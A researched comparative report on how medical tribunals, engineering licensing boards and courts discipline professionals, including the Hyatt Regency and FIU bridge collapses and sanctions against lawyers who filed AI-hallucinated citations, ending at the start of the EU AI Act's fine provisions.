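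An innocent doctor cannot sincerely show remorse for something that never happened, and a guilty one who denies the charge may lose credit by admitting it only after the tribunal has made its findings. The GMC's guidance says that doctors may defend themselves robustly and require the regulator to prove its case, and that it may be unrealistic to expect them to accept every finding immediately and with full sincerity. Blake Morgan's *Dr Olumide Lookman Yusuff v General Medical Council 2018 EWHC 13 Admin* describes an earlier case in which a tribunal suspended Yusuff for six months so that he could gain full insight. He appealed, complaining that it had questioned him unfairly about his past denials. Mrs Justice Yip cautioned against treating a doctor's claim of innocence as a lack of insight.

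This principle is hard to follow in practice. In *Tripathi* the doctor denied the alleged acts. The tribunal believed the patient, then found his insight limited because he did not sufficiently understand why he had acted that way, although a doctor who denies an act cannot explain his motive for it. The tribunal recognised part of this difficulty and said it should not expect a sudden conversion the day after the findings. It suspended him partly to give him time to reflect.

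A review hearing at the end of a suspension lets a later panel see what the doctor has done with that time, and some doctors have done nothing. *Surgeon who sent wound photos on WhatsApp handed further suspension* (Pye, 2026) describes a plastic surgeon whom a tribunal suspended for six months in February 2026. He had sent two photos of a patient's leg wound, with a screen in the background that could identify the patient. He did not engage with the process, so a review panel added a year. His suspensions total 18 months, longer than Gilbert's 12, for much less serious conduct.

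Doctors who have been struck off can be restored to the register. *Doctor struck off after plagiarism reinstated to medical register* (Pye, 2026) describes a trainee in children's medicine who was suspended for nine months for submitting plagiarised university work. He did not take part in the review, and a panel struck him off in 2020. In 2026 a panel restored him after accepting that he had shown insight and remorse.

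Reviews are a sensible response to a doctor's denial, because they replace a guess made days after the findings with evidence gathered over months. However, a suspended doctor cannot provide some of that evidence, because they cannot show that they now treat patients more safely. Conditions on practice would allow this, but they are suitable only when patients are safe in the meantime. Only studies of repeat offending can show whether doctors who convince a panel of their insight go on to behave better.

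### American medical boards

Medical boards in the United States rely more on supervised practice. Each state licenses its own doctors, and its board commonly settles a case through a consent order, in which the doctor agrees to a sanction without a full hearing. The closest British equivalent is an undertaking.

Many of these orders put the doctor on probation, with terms such as courses, drug tests, a chaperone or another doctor who reviews patient records. A board may also revoke the licence but not enforce the revocation as long as the doctor obeys the terms. The board can then rely less on judging the doctor's remorse, because it can watch how the doctor works. Patients bear the risk if supervision fails.

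Some orders let a doctor accept the terms without admitting the allegations. This avoids a problem in British hearings, where denying the allegations can count against the doctor. Such orders also give innocent doctors who cannot afford a long case a reason to sign.

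## How do engineering boards discipline engineers and their firms?

An American engineer who designs a bridge or a building for the public puts a personal seal on the drawings. That engineer then answers for the whole design, including the parts that other people drew. If the work is bad enough, a state board can take away the engineer's licence, and in many states it can also discipline the engineer's company. The standards for American lawyers and the guidance for British doctors deal only with individuals.

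### The seal and responsible charge

Most people who work on a large design need no licence. In Texas, an engineer's employee may work without one unless the employee has responsible charge, meaning authority over the design and the people producing it. One purpose of licensing, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Texas Engineering and Land Surveying Practice Acts and Rules* (2026), is to "fix responsibility for work done". Dozens of people can work on a design, and a defect may not show for years, so it helps to settle in advance who will answer for it.

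Under the Missouri law applied in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988), an engineer who sealed any plan became responsible for the whole project unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. It was a crime for an engineer to seal plans that he had neither prepared nor personally supervised.

### The Texas penalty table

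The Texas board publishes a table of more than 40 violations with a suggested sanction for each. These are some of them:

| Violation | Effect on the licence | Money penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence | Revocation | $5,000 |
| Sealing work that endangers the public | Revocation | $5,000 |
| Incompetence, including work outside the engineer's expertise | Three-year suspension | $5,000 |
| Fraudulent or deceitful statements | Two-year suspension | $4,000 |
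| Failure to exercise care and diligence | One-year suspension | $2,500 |
| Misleading statements | One-year suspension | $1,500 |
| Sealing work the engineer neither did nor directly supervised | Reprimand | $1,500 |
| Failure to answer the board's letters | Reprimand | $750 |

The board can go above or below these suggestions after weighing six factors: the seriousness of the violation, including any hazard to the public; earlier violations; the penalty needed to deter future ones; efforts to correct the violation, or resistance to correcting it; economic harm to property or the environment; and anything else that bears on justice and public welfare, such as profit from the violation.

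Suppose an engineer designs the roof of a school hall and gets the load wrong. If he made a careless slip, the table points to a one-year suspension. If he had only designed drains before, he was working outside his expertise, and the suspension rises to three years. If he never calculated the load, the board could call it gross negligence and revoke his licence.

If the error was careless, and he found it himself, told the school and paid for stronger beams before the roof went up, his correction would count in his favour, and the board could let him serve the whole suspension on probation. If he instead ignored a builder's warning and let the work go on, his resistance would count against him. The board can also treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $5,000 each, so 30 days could cost him up to $150,000.

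Of the four factors that recur in law and medicine, only repair appears by name on the Texas list. The board could consider inexperience or an apology under the list's last factor, but it doesn't have to. Intent matters mainly in deciding which violation applies. For example, a fraudulent statement leads to twice the suspension of a misleading one. This makes the table easy to use, but much of the argument is then about how to classify the conduct. The same bad drawing can be described as "failure to exercise care" or as "gross negligence", and the penalty for gross negligence ends a career.

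The list of violations also changes. The Texas Secretary of State's *22 TAC §139.35(b)* shows an amendment that deleted failure to consider the societal and environmental impact of one's actions, which had carried a reprimand and a $2,500 penalty. The table in force since January 2026 omits it.

Another Texas regulator, the Texas Board of Professional Geoscientists, is more explicit about speed of repair. Its *TBPG Penalty Matrix* (2020) lists refusing or failing to act promptly after notice of a violation as one mark of a case at the third level of severity.

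Florida's penalties rise with each repeat offence. *Florida-Laws & Rules for Professional Engineers*, a training course from Ezekiel Enterprises, reproduces the penalty ranges for engineers who seal work beyond their competence. A first offence can bring penalties from a reprimand with a $1,000 fine and a year's probation to a one-year suspension. A second starts at a one-year suspension followed by two years' probation, and a third means revocation.

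Boards can also restrict part of a licence. Under the settlement in the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Filed Final Order Freijo* (2026), an engineer may not do fire protection or fire alarm work until he passes the national fire protection exam, but he can continue other engineering. An exam result is easier to verify than a doctor's insight, though it tests knowledge and not care. A breach also tends to leave evidence. For example, Edgar Munoz's licence barred him from structural work until he passed a 16-hour exam, but he sealed structural documents without passing it. According to the board's *Edgar S. Munoz*, he agreed to give up his licence, and the board filed its final order in December 2025.

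### Disciplining the firm

A firm sets the deadlines, hires the staff and decides how much checking a design gets. If a board can act only against the engineer, the firm can hire another one and carry on as before.

In Texas, a business must register before it offers consulting engineering to the public, and the board can suspend or revoke that registration. Most of the suggested sanctions for firms are mild and concern paperwork. For doing engineering work without registering, they are a voluntary compliance agreement and a $500 penalty the first time, then a cease-and-desist order and a $1,500 penalty the second time. The table of sanctions for firms has no entry for a dangerous design, so the board would have to rely on its general powers to punish a firm for one. The same six factors apply to firms and to people, which is workable because a board can establish all of them, including whether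 a firm corrected its mistake, without deciding what anyone felt.

Other states do use their powers against companies. The Wyoming Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Finalized Disciplinary Actions* (2025) lists reprimands and civil penalties against three engineering companies in the first half of 2025. The board says its previous decisions do not bind it.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

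On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. G.C.E. International had done the structural engineering. Its president, Jack Gillum, had put his seal on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, an employee, ran the project under Gillum's supervision.

The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both, so each walkway put its own weight on the rods. Havens Steel, the steel fabricator, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. The connections on the upper walkway would then carry the weight of both, twice their original load.

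Duncan approved the change without doing the necessary calculations and assured an architect that it was safe. When a technician asked him about the rods, he said that two were "basically the same as the one rod concept". The original connections had only 60% of the strength the city's building code required, and the change reduced this to 31%.

The engineers had another chance to find the fault when the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner asked G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium for an extra fee. The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

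Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both men grossly negligent. The board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate of authority, without which it could not practise engineering in the state. The Court of Appeals upheld all three revocations in 1988, more than six years after the collapse. It reversed one finding of misconduct against Gillum over the atrium check because the board had never charged him with it.

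Missouri law at the time did not discipline engineers for ordinary negligence, so the case depended on whether the engineers' negligence was gross. The commission defined gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty" and inferred that state of mind from the engineers' conduct. West Virginia's highest court made a similar inference about the lawyer Brian Bailey. The Missouri Court of Appeals added that the care an engineer owes rises with the danger, so a lapse that would be inadvertence in a harmless setting may be conscious indifference where many lives are at stake.

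The engineers pointed out that one of their errors, specifying ordinary steel instead of high-strength steel for the rods, had not caused the collapse. The court held that this was irrelevant because they could be disciplined as soon as their design went into the building, even if the walkways had never fallen. Unlike the American standards for lawyers, the Missouri law did not take injury into account, so the board could have acted before anyone was hurt.

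The engineers also argued that their profession customarily left such connections to the steel company. The court rejected this because the statute gave the duty to the engineer, and custom could not override it.

Gillum objected to losing his licence over Duncan's failures. Courts do not normally penalise an employer who has done nothing wrong, unless a statute requires it. The judges held Gillum responsible anyway, partly on the usual ground that discipline is not punishment, which is least convincing when someone else made the mistake. Their better reason was that the law attached this responsibility to the seal, and Gillum accepted both the responsibility and payment for it when he sealed the drawings. He was also at fault himself, since the commission found that he had sealed a crucial drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had.

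### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University fell onto the cars below, killing five motorists and a construction worker. FIGG Bridge Engineers designed the bridge, and W. Denney Pate was the firm's engineer in charge.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined design errors, the independent design review, and weak oversight of the response to visible damage before the collapse. According to Equipment World's *Firm blamed for deadly FIU pedestrian bridge collapse suspended from federal contracts*, the NTSB blamed FIGG's faulty calculations and the firm's failure to deal properly with the cracking.

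In July 2020 the Federal Highway Administration, which helps pay for American roads and bridges and was a source of FIGG's income, suspended the firm from federally funded projects and proposed to bar it for ten years. Construction Dive quotes the official reason, "to protect the public interest". The firm's chief executive, Linda Figg, told a court that the company would probably not survive. ENR's *Judge Rejects FIGG's Motion to Halt 10-Year Debarment* reports that the suspension also covered Pate and that a federal judge refused to block it. In 2021 the agency barred the firm until 2029.

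According to the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *W. Denny Pate*, the board accepted Pate's voluntary surrender of his licence and his waiver of any right to reapply in Florida. The published entry is a single sentence with no finding about the bridge, whereas the Missouri commission's decision on the Hyatt ran to 442 pages. A surrender is quicker and protects the public from that engineer just as well, at least in that state, but other engineers learn nothing from it about what he did wrong.

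In September 2023 the highway agency also proposed to bar Linda Figg and nine affiliated companies. It argued that the companies shared an owner, managers and offices with FIGG Bridge Engineers and intended to keep seeking bridge contracts, according to CBS News' *FIU bridge collapse leads to legal fight*. The companies replied that no evidence connected them or their owner to the errors. A federal judge dismissed their lawsuit in 2024, as the News Service of Florida's *A judge rejects a lawsuit filed by companies affiliated with a firm* (2024) reports, but later let a suit go forward, according to WLRN (2025). By April 2026 the dispute had reached a federal appeals court, according to Justia's listing for *Linda Figg, et al v. Federal Highway Administration, et al* (2026).

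Barring one company achieves little if the same managers can bid for bridges under another name. But shared ownership is poor evidence that another company's designs are unsafe. It would be more useful to know whether the people who were responsible for checking designs at FIGG Bridge Engineers now do the same job at the affiliates.

### Engineers who need no licence

A board could discipline Gillum or Pate only because the law required them to have a licence. Many engineers don't need one. Missouri exempted people who worked for a manufacturer on its own products, which seems to have included the staff of Havens Steel. The court treated this as a reason to be strict with Gillum and Duncan, because if they could hand engineering decisions to people outside the board's reach, nobody would be accountable for those decisions.

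Texas has a similar rule, often called the industrial exemption. A company and its full-time staff need no licence to research, design, make or service the company's own products, which the law expressly says can include software. Most software engineers therefore have no licence that a board could suspend. The exemption does not cover people who offer engineering services to the public. A consultant hired to design the controls for a city's water plant would probably need a licence, but the employees of a company that builds and sells a chatbot would not.

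Treating products differently makes some sense because a manufacturer can test a product many times before selling it, while a bridge designer usually gets one attempt. Also, when a manufactured part goes into a building, a licensed engineer is still responsible for the building. In Texas, that engineer can insist that the manufacturer have its plans sealed.

A chatbot sold directly to the public has no such engineer behind it. Proposals to license AI engineers would have to narrow the exemption or work around it. However, the Texas board can make a rule that certain manufactured products must carry a licensed engineer's seal if public safety requires it. The same section of the law counts software as a product, so the board could arguably demand a seal on some AI systems without a new statute.

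## What happens when licensed professionals misuse AI?

Most people who build AI hold no professional licence, but many who use it at work do. Some of the best evidence of what happens when licensed professionals misuse AI comes from lawyers. Hundreds of them have filed hallucinated citations, which are references to court cases or quotations that an AI system made up. Judges and disciplinary bodies have had to handle these cases under rules that mostly predate chatbots.

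Lawyers' mistakes are also unusually easy to catch. A brief is usually a public document, the other side has good reason to check it, and a cited case either exists or doesn't. If a doctor copies a wrong dose from a chatbot, the evidence is in a confidential medical record, and nobody may ever look for it.

### How a made-up case reaches a judge

A lawyer might ask a chatbot for cases that support an argument, or have it draft part of a brief. The answer includes citations that look right, with the names of the parties, a volume and page number, and a year. If nobody looks them up, they go to the court. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, recounts the first high-profile example in the American federal courts, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a brief cited seven cases that did not exist. One of them came with a panel of judges that included Patrick Higginbotham,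 a real judge on Elrod's own court, the Fifth Circuit. (It hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.)

The lawyer who signs a brief often isn't the person who used the AI. *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concerns a California immigration firm where unlicensed law graduates wrote the briefs. Mike Singh Sethi signed them, and William Rounds argued the case in court. Both admitted that they did not normally check the citations. *Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025) describes a similar failure in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), involving a national firm with a written AI policy. A partner broke the policy by adding ChatGPT's citations to a colleague's draft. The colleague checked the facts, grammar and style before signing, but not the citations.

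The Ninth Circuit judges held that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, whatever tool produced it. The signature certifies that the signer has reviewed the document, much as an engineer's seal does on a drawing. Sethi's explanation that he had relied on his staff therefore did not excuse him.

A made-up case is easier to catch than a real case that the AI has misdescribed, because a quick search shows that it doesn't exist. The Ninth Circuit judges warned that misdescribed cases may do more damage in the long run, since someone has to read the whole opinion to notice the problem. AI research tools built for lawyers also misdescribe cases. In 2024 tests, they gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, though newer versions may do better.

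### Who sanctions the lawyer

The judge who receives the brief can act at once. American trial judges can sanction lawyers for filings with no basis in law, and federal appeals courts can discipline them for "conduct unbecoming" a member of the court's bar. Sanctions under the Ninth Circuit's rules range from counselling and education to fines, suspension and disbarment.

These sanctions apply only in the court that imposes them. A lawyer suspended by the Ninth Circuit can still draft wills or appear before a state judge, unless the state also acts. Many judges therefore send their orders to the state body that licenses the lawyer. Regulators can also impose reciprocal discipline, sanctioning a lawyer because another authority already has. For example, Law360's *New York Court Censures Attorney For AI Misuse In Texas Federal Court* (2026) reports that a New York appeals court censured a lawyer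 whom a federal judge in Texas had reprimanded over AI errors.

A licence case takes much longer than a court fine. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), a federal judge fined the Cleveland lawyer Arleesha Wilson $7,500 in October 2025 for citing four cases that did not exist. The state disciplinary board heard her case in March 2026, and the Ohio Supreme Court suspended her that November, 13 months after the fine.

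Courts disagree about whether AI needs rules of its own. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the idea after many public commenters said existing rules already required accurate filings. By contrast, Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, notes that California's state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist. The Texas Supreme Court has given preliminary approval to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing vouches that its citations and quotations are not fabricated.

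### How many cases there are, and how many lead to discipline

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main count of court decisions about content that generative AI made up. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, excludes other fake citations and other uses of AI in court. It listed 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to Demir, and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

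The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he may be right, although earlier improvements did not last. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of fake citations fell from around 25% for models of the GPT-3.5 generation to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The study did not cover models released in 2026.

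The fall could also partly reflect a change in the kind of error. The database contains only problems that somebody noticed, and in 933 of the 2,203 matters the lawyer or litigant had cited a real case for something it does not support. If AI now invents fewer cases and misdescribes more real ones, judges will miss more errors and the count will drop. American courts receive millions of filings a year, and Charlotin doesn't think there are that many such cases, "all things considered".

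About half of the people responsible for false AI material in court are representing themselves, so they have no licence to lose. *Citing the Unseen* (2026), a comparison of cases from several countries, puts their share at about 50% by late 2025, against 43% for lawyers. Judges usually just warn people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York state judges dealt with at least 13 cases of false AI material in a year and did not impose large fines on the non-lawyers.

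*Citing the Unseen* estimates that about nine in ten incidents end without a formal professional sanction. Judges mostly strike out the false material or issue a warning, and the remaining tenth lead to sanctions or a referral for discipline. The figure makes courts look more lenient towards lawyers than they are, because it includes many people whom no professional body could discipline. If every sanction and referral went to a lawyer, the rate for lawyers would be nearly one in four. The estimate also predates the suspensions of 2026.

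### Lying about it afterwards

The judge in *Mata* fined the lawyers $5,000 and ordered them to notify their client and the judges involved. Fines have not changed much since. In 2026 two federal appeals courts each imposed fines of $2,500 per lawyer, but one also suspended the lawyers in its case for six months. The judges in that case attributed most of the difference to what the lawyers did after the mistake.

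Feldman's *After the Hallucination* (2026) found the same pattern in 100 recent American cases involving lawyers, drawn from Charlotin's database. Nearly every case with a highly material error ended in a serious consequence. Serious consequences were much more common when lawyers misled the court, shifted the blame or made new errors after being warned, and much less common when they promptly admitted the mistake. Candour may not explain the whole gap, since lawyers who confess quickly may also have made smaller mistakes, but judges often say outright that it affected the sanction.

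In *Fletcher*, a trial judge had ordered a Texas lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 for failing to investigate a claim. His colleague Heather Hersh wrote the reply brief in the appeal against that sanction. The appeal judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in it. Hersh first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges didn't believe her and sent more questions. She then named several legal databases, but the judges searched the summaries there and found none of the false quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked directly, and said it had only helped her organise her arguments. Judge Elrod concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and had probably helped with Hersh's first answer to the court. Elrod wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility.

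Sethi and Rounds's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real cases that did not contain them. When Rounds noticed the fake cases, Sethi asked the court to correct "typographical errors" by substituting two real cases with similar names. The replacements had different volume and page numbers and did not support the argument. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was possible.

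Mistyping could not have produced those errors, so the judges inferred that both lawyers knew their explanation was false. They also found that Sethi had recently corrected fake citations in another case by calling them "errors", without disclosing that AI had invented them. Besides the fines and suspensions, the judges ordered both lawyers to send the decision to all their clients, opponents and judges in pending cases. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also state under penalty of perjury whether AI helped write a filing.

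The clients in *LNU* won their appeal, so it is hard to say that the fake cases did them much harm. Under the American Bar Association's standards, that would normally favour a lighter sanction. The judges attributed the severity of the suspension to the repeated lack of candour, and said that an early disclosure and apology might have led to a lesser sanction. Sethi and Rounds eventually apologised, but in the same response they still insisted that they had believed the typing-error explanation.

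The lawyer's state of mind in these cases therefore changes partway through. Failing to check a citation is usually careless, but falsely telling a judge that AI wasn't involved is usually deliberate. A regulator who looks only at the brief will see negligence and may miss dishonesty in the month that followed.

A licensing tribunal in Ontario reached a similar result in July 2026, when it suspended the Toronto lawyer Mary Hyun-Sook Lee for six months and ordered her to pay the Law Society of Ontario $10,000. Her written argument in an estate case had cited only non-existent or irrelevant cases, and she had lied to the court about using ChatGPT. Mach (2026), in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied*, reports that this may be the first time a Canadian lawyer has lost the right to practise, even temporarily, partly over AI. The tribunal had not published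 its reasons when it announced the sanction, so it was unclear how much of the suspension was for the fake cases and how much for the lie. Lee had told the court that she lied out of fear and "sheer embarrassment". Such motives are probably common, which is a good reason for regulators to publicize the lighter sanctions for owning up, since a frightened lawyer may not know about them.

### Does fixing the problem help?

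A lawyer who misuses AI can satisfy the court by correcting the error early. *Parade of Horribles*, an article from the Washington State Bar Association, describes a firm in Oregon that filed a brief with two fake citations in 2025. The firm promptly acknowledged them and took remedial steps on its own, and the federal court was satisfied.

Fixing the problem later has helped lawyers much less. After the *LNU* suspension, disciplinary lawyers for the US government asked the Board of Immigration Appeals, which also disciplines immigration court lawyers, to suspend Sethi as well. He objected that he had worked extensively to prevent further misconduct, that a disclosure or verification requirement would control any remaining risk, and that his clients would suffer. In *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI*, Mullane (2026) rejected these arguments for the Board. The regulations create a presumption that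 the Board will follow a federal court's suspension, and Sethi had not rebutted it. The Board found his claims about his clients vague and speculative, and suspended him for six months, starting from the same day as the Ninth Circuit's suspension.

The Board's sanction probably harmed him more than the original one, because his firm mainly handles immigration matters. It also shows a weakness of reciprocal discipline. The second regulator starts from the first one's conclusion, so a lawyer who has since changed gets little credit. A British medical tribunal would have had to consider whether he was still a risk.

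Still, the Board's decision was reasonable on these facts. Sethi's main reform was to hire a licensed lawyer to read every brief. That addresses careless checking, but the Ninth Circuit had suspended him mostly for misleading judges, which a second reader does little to prevent.

Wilson did little to repair the damage. When the federal judge told her to produce the four missing cases or explain why she couldn't, she sent 1,395 pages of other cases. At the next hearing she offered three substitutes before admitting that she had used AI. She agreed to pay the $7,500 fine at $250 a month, but had paid nothing by the time of her disciplinary hearing.

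The Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely, the harshest sanction in any of these cases, but the fake citations were a small part of the reason. The complaint covered five client matters. In one, she neglected a dispute over a roof, which led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. The fine for the fake citations was little more than 1% of the more than $647,000 she owed in all. Her case is better evidence of how regulators treat lawyers who fail many clients than of how they treat AI misuse.

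Apology is harder to separate from the other factors, since lawyers usually apologise while admitting the mistake. Some now use their remorse to argue for a particular sanction. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a lawyer who had filed fake citations pointed to his "extreme remorse" and suggested that the court fine him $1,000. The judge replied that AI had not changed the standards for choosing a sanction.

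### "I did not know AI could do this"

A lawyer who has practised for 30 years may still be inexperienced with AI. In 2023 a lawyer's claim of ignorance was at least believable, because few people outside the field knew that a chatbot could invent a court case. It was not a complete defence, and the judge in *Mata* still fined the lawyers for failing to verify what ChatGPT gave them.

In early cases, judges were more lenient when the person had no lawyer or corrected the error quickly. A British tribunal, for instance, declined to make a self-represented claimant pay costs, reasoning that the claimant had acted honestly and that the public was still getting used to AI.

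By 2026, pleading ignorance of AI's risks did little to help American lawyers. In February, Elrod pointed to years of news stories, training courses and warnings from judges, and wrote that if ignorance of the risks had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". The same month, the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sanctioned a lawyer who had cited seven fake cases from ChatGPT, though she said she never meant to misrepresent the law. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* explains that the court applied an objective standard to her conduct, so her good intentions did not settle the matter.

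In June the Ninth Circuit went a step further and held that it generally doesn't matter whether a lawyer knew that AI makes things up. Lawyers must read the cases they cite, and doing so will expose the fake ones even if they know nothing about AI. This is the best answer to lawyers who plead ignorance of AI. Levin, the critic of the American Bar Association's standards, argued that inexperience should reduce a sanction only if it caused the misconduct. Here the cause was a failure to read the cases, and inexperience with AI doesn't explain that because every lawyer knows how to read a case.

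Many lawyers now say instead that they did not know anyone had used AI, which has been the most popular excuse since 2023, according to Ars Technica's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*. They usually blame an assistant, and a few have blamed clients. One California lawyer said he had mistaken Google's AI summaries for ordinary search results. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, these excuses also fail, at least for whoever signed the brief. Ignorance of AI is still a somewhat reasonable excuse for people without a lawyer, because nobody taught them to look up a case and many legal databases cost money.

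### Oregon's price per fake citation

In 2025, Oregon's Court of Appeals developed a formula that fines lawyers by the number of fake citations and quotations they file. A federal judge in Oregon used it that December in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. The lawyers had cited 15 fake cases and used eight fabricated quotations in three briefs, and the judge fined the lead lawyer $15,500. That total fits a fine of $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation.

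The table applies those prices to some of the other cases.

| Case | Fake material | Fine at Oregon's prices | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Oregon firm that owned up | 2 cases | $1,000 | Accepted the firm's own remedial steps |
| Wilson's federal case | 4 cases | $2,000 | $7,500 fine |
| *LNU* (opening brief) | 2 cases, 2 quotations | $3,000 | $2,500 fine each and six months' suspension |
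| *Fletcher* | 16 quotations | $16,000 | $2,500 fine |

The two methods would rank the lawyers quite differently. Under Oregon's fines, Hersh is by far the worst offender, and the Ninth Circuit lawyers, who misled judges repeatedly, look almost harmless. A formula is predictable and spares the judge from deciding whether an apology is sincere. But it counts mistakes, and their number depends largely on how long the brief was and how much of it the AI wrote. It also gives lawyers no reason to admit their mistakes, because the fine is the same either way. And it has no obvious fine for a real case that the AI has misdescribed.

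In addition to the presumptive fine set by the formula, the judge in *Couvrette* struck out the briefs, ordered payment of the other side's legal fees for the affected work, and sent the decision to the state bar, after noting the lead lawyer's "total lack of remorse". The judge also permanently dismissed the clients' claims because one client seemed to have helped produce the fake citations. This combination seems sensible, because a fixed fine covers the time that the court and the other side waste on each fake case, and separate sanctions can respond to the person's conduct.

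### Are courts punishing honest mistakes too hard?

Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, think some sanctions against lawyers who misuse AI are too harsh. Their main example is *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which three lawyers filed two routine motions with five fake citations. Judge Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to give a copy of her decision to every client, colleague, opposing lawyer and judge in their current cases.

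Artigliere and Hamilton object that only one of the three lawyers knew about the AI. The motions stated the law correctly apart from the citations, so the other side lost little beyond the time it took to find the errors. All three admitted fault and apologised, and their firm checked 2,400 citations in 330 other filings and found no more fakes.

Some similar cases ended more mildly. In *In re Martin*, also from 2025, a bankruptcy lawyer who had cited fabricated authorities in a brief withdrew it and accepted responsibility. The judge fined the lawyer $5,500 and ordered the lawyer and a senior partner to take an AI course. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers from two large firms left fake citations in a document even after the judge had asked about two of them. The judge ordered the firms to pay $31,000, but found the individual lawyers' apologies sincere and did not name them.

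To make such decisions more consistent, Artigliere and Hamilton propose scoring each case as low, medium or high on four things: the harm, each lawyer's culpability, the lawyer's candour and efforts to repair the harm, and the need for deterrence. Mostly low scores would lead to a corrected filing, payment of the other side's costs, a written admonition or a course. Higher scores would lead to a public reprimand, and still higher ones to removal from the case, suspension from that court or referral to the bar. This is close to the American Bar Association's method. The main additions are a separate judgment for each lawyer, based on that person's role, and a check on whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

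Their argument is persuasive about the differences in blame among the three lawyers in *Johnson*. The partner who pasted in ChatGPT's answers against firm policy was more to blame than the colleague who trusted his edits, yet all three received essentially the same sanction. The argument is weaker as a defence of the colleague, who signed the motions without checking the citations. An ordinary citation check would have caught the fakes even if no one suspected AI.

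Judge Manasco reasoned that nothing milder would deter other lawyers. Liu and colleagues report that some judges have agreed that earlier, lighter sanctions did not work. The number of cases did keep rising through 2025 while judges were imposing fines. But if Charlotin is right that better AI explains most of the decline in cases in 2026, that decline is poor evidence that harsh sanctions work.

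The penalty a lawyer receives for misusing AI depends on which judge reads the brief. This is more of a problem than overreaction, which does not seem to be common, since Feldman found that lawyers who promptly admit a mistake do better. In a June 2026 order described in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from a Mississippi case after both sides had filed fake citations. She also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from the federal district for two years, four times as long as the suspension that Sethi and Rounds received, though the ban may harm them less because it covers only one district. By contrast, UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", over the dissent of a judge who wanted sanctions.

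### The same mistake by a doctor or an engineer

The rules for doctors and engineers would treat careless use of AI differently. Suppose a British doctor pastes an AI summary into a patient's notes without reading it, and the summary gets a drug dose wrong. If the doctor notices, tells the patient and starts checking every summary, a tribunal could well find that the doctor is no longer a risk and impose no sanction, even if the patient became ill. If the doctor secretly changes the notes, the case becomes about dishonesty, and the doctor can expect a suspension.

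If an engineer in Texas sealed an AI system's calculations without checking them, the penalty would depend on how the board classified the conduct. It could range from a reprimand for sealing unsupervised work to revocation for gross negligence. The board would have to decide whether a person can "directly supervise" software, and whether sealing unchecked output is careless or something worse.

Injury would probably count for more in both professions than it has in the lawyers' cases. Opposing lawyers and judges read briefs before anyone relies on them, and they caught many of the fake citations in time, but a patient may take a wrong dose within hours, before anyone catches the error.

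## What penalties do AI laws set, and what must regulators weigh?

Most AI companies hold no licence that a regulator could revoke, so AI laws rely mainly on fines. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets some of the largest and lists factors that regulators should consider when setting them. Texas, California, New York and South Korea have shorter laws with much smaller fines. Texas also gives a company 60 days to fix a breach before the state can sue, and South Korea has put off fines for at least a year.

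### The EU's maximum fines

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the maximum fine depends on the kind of breach. For a large company, the maximum is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a banned practice, such as social scoring | €35 million | 7% |
| Breaking most other duties of developers and deployers | €15 million | 3% |
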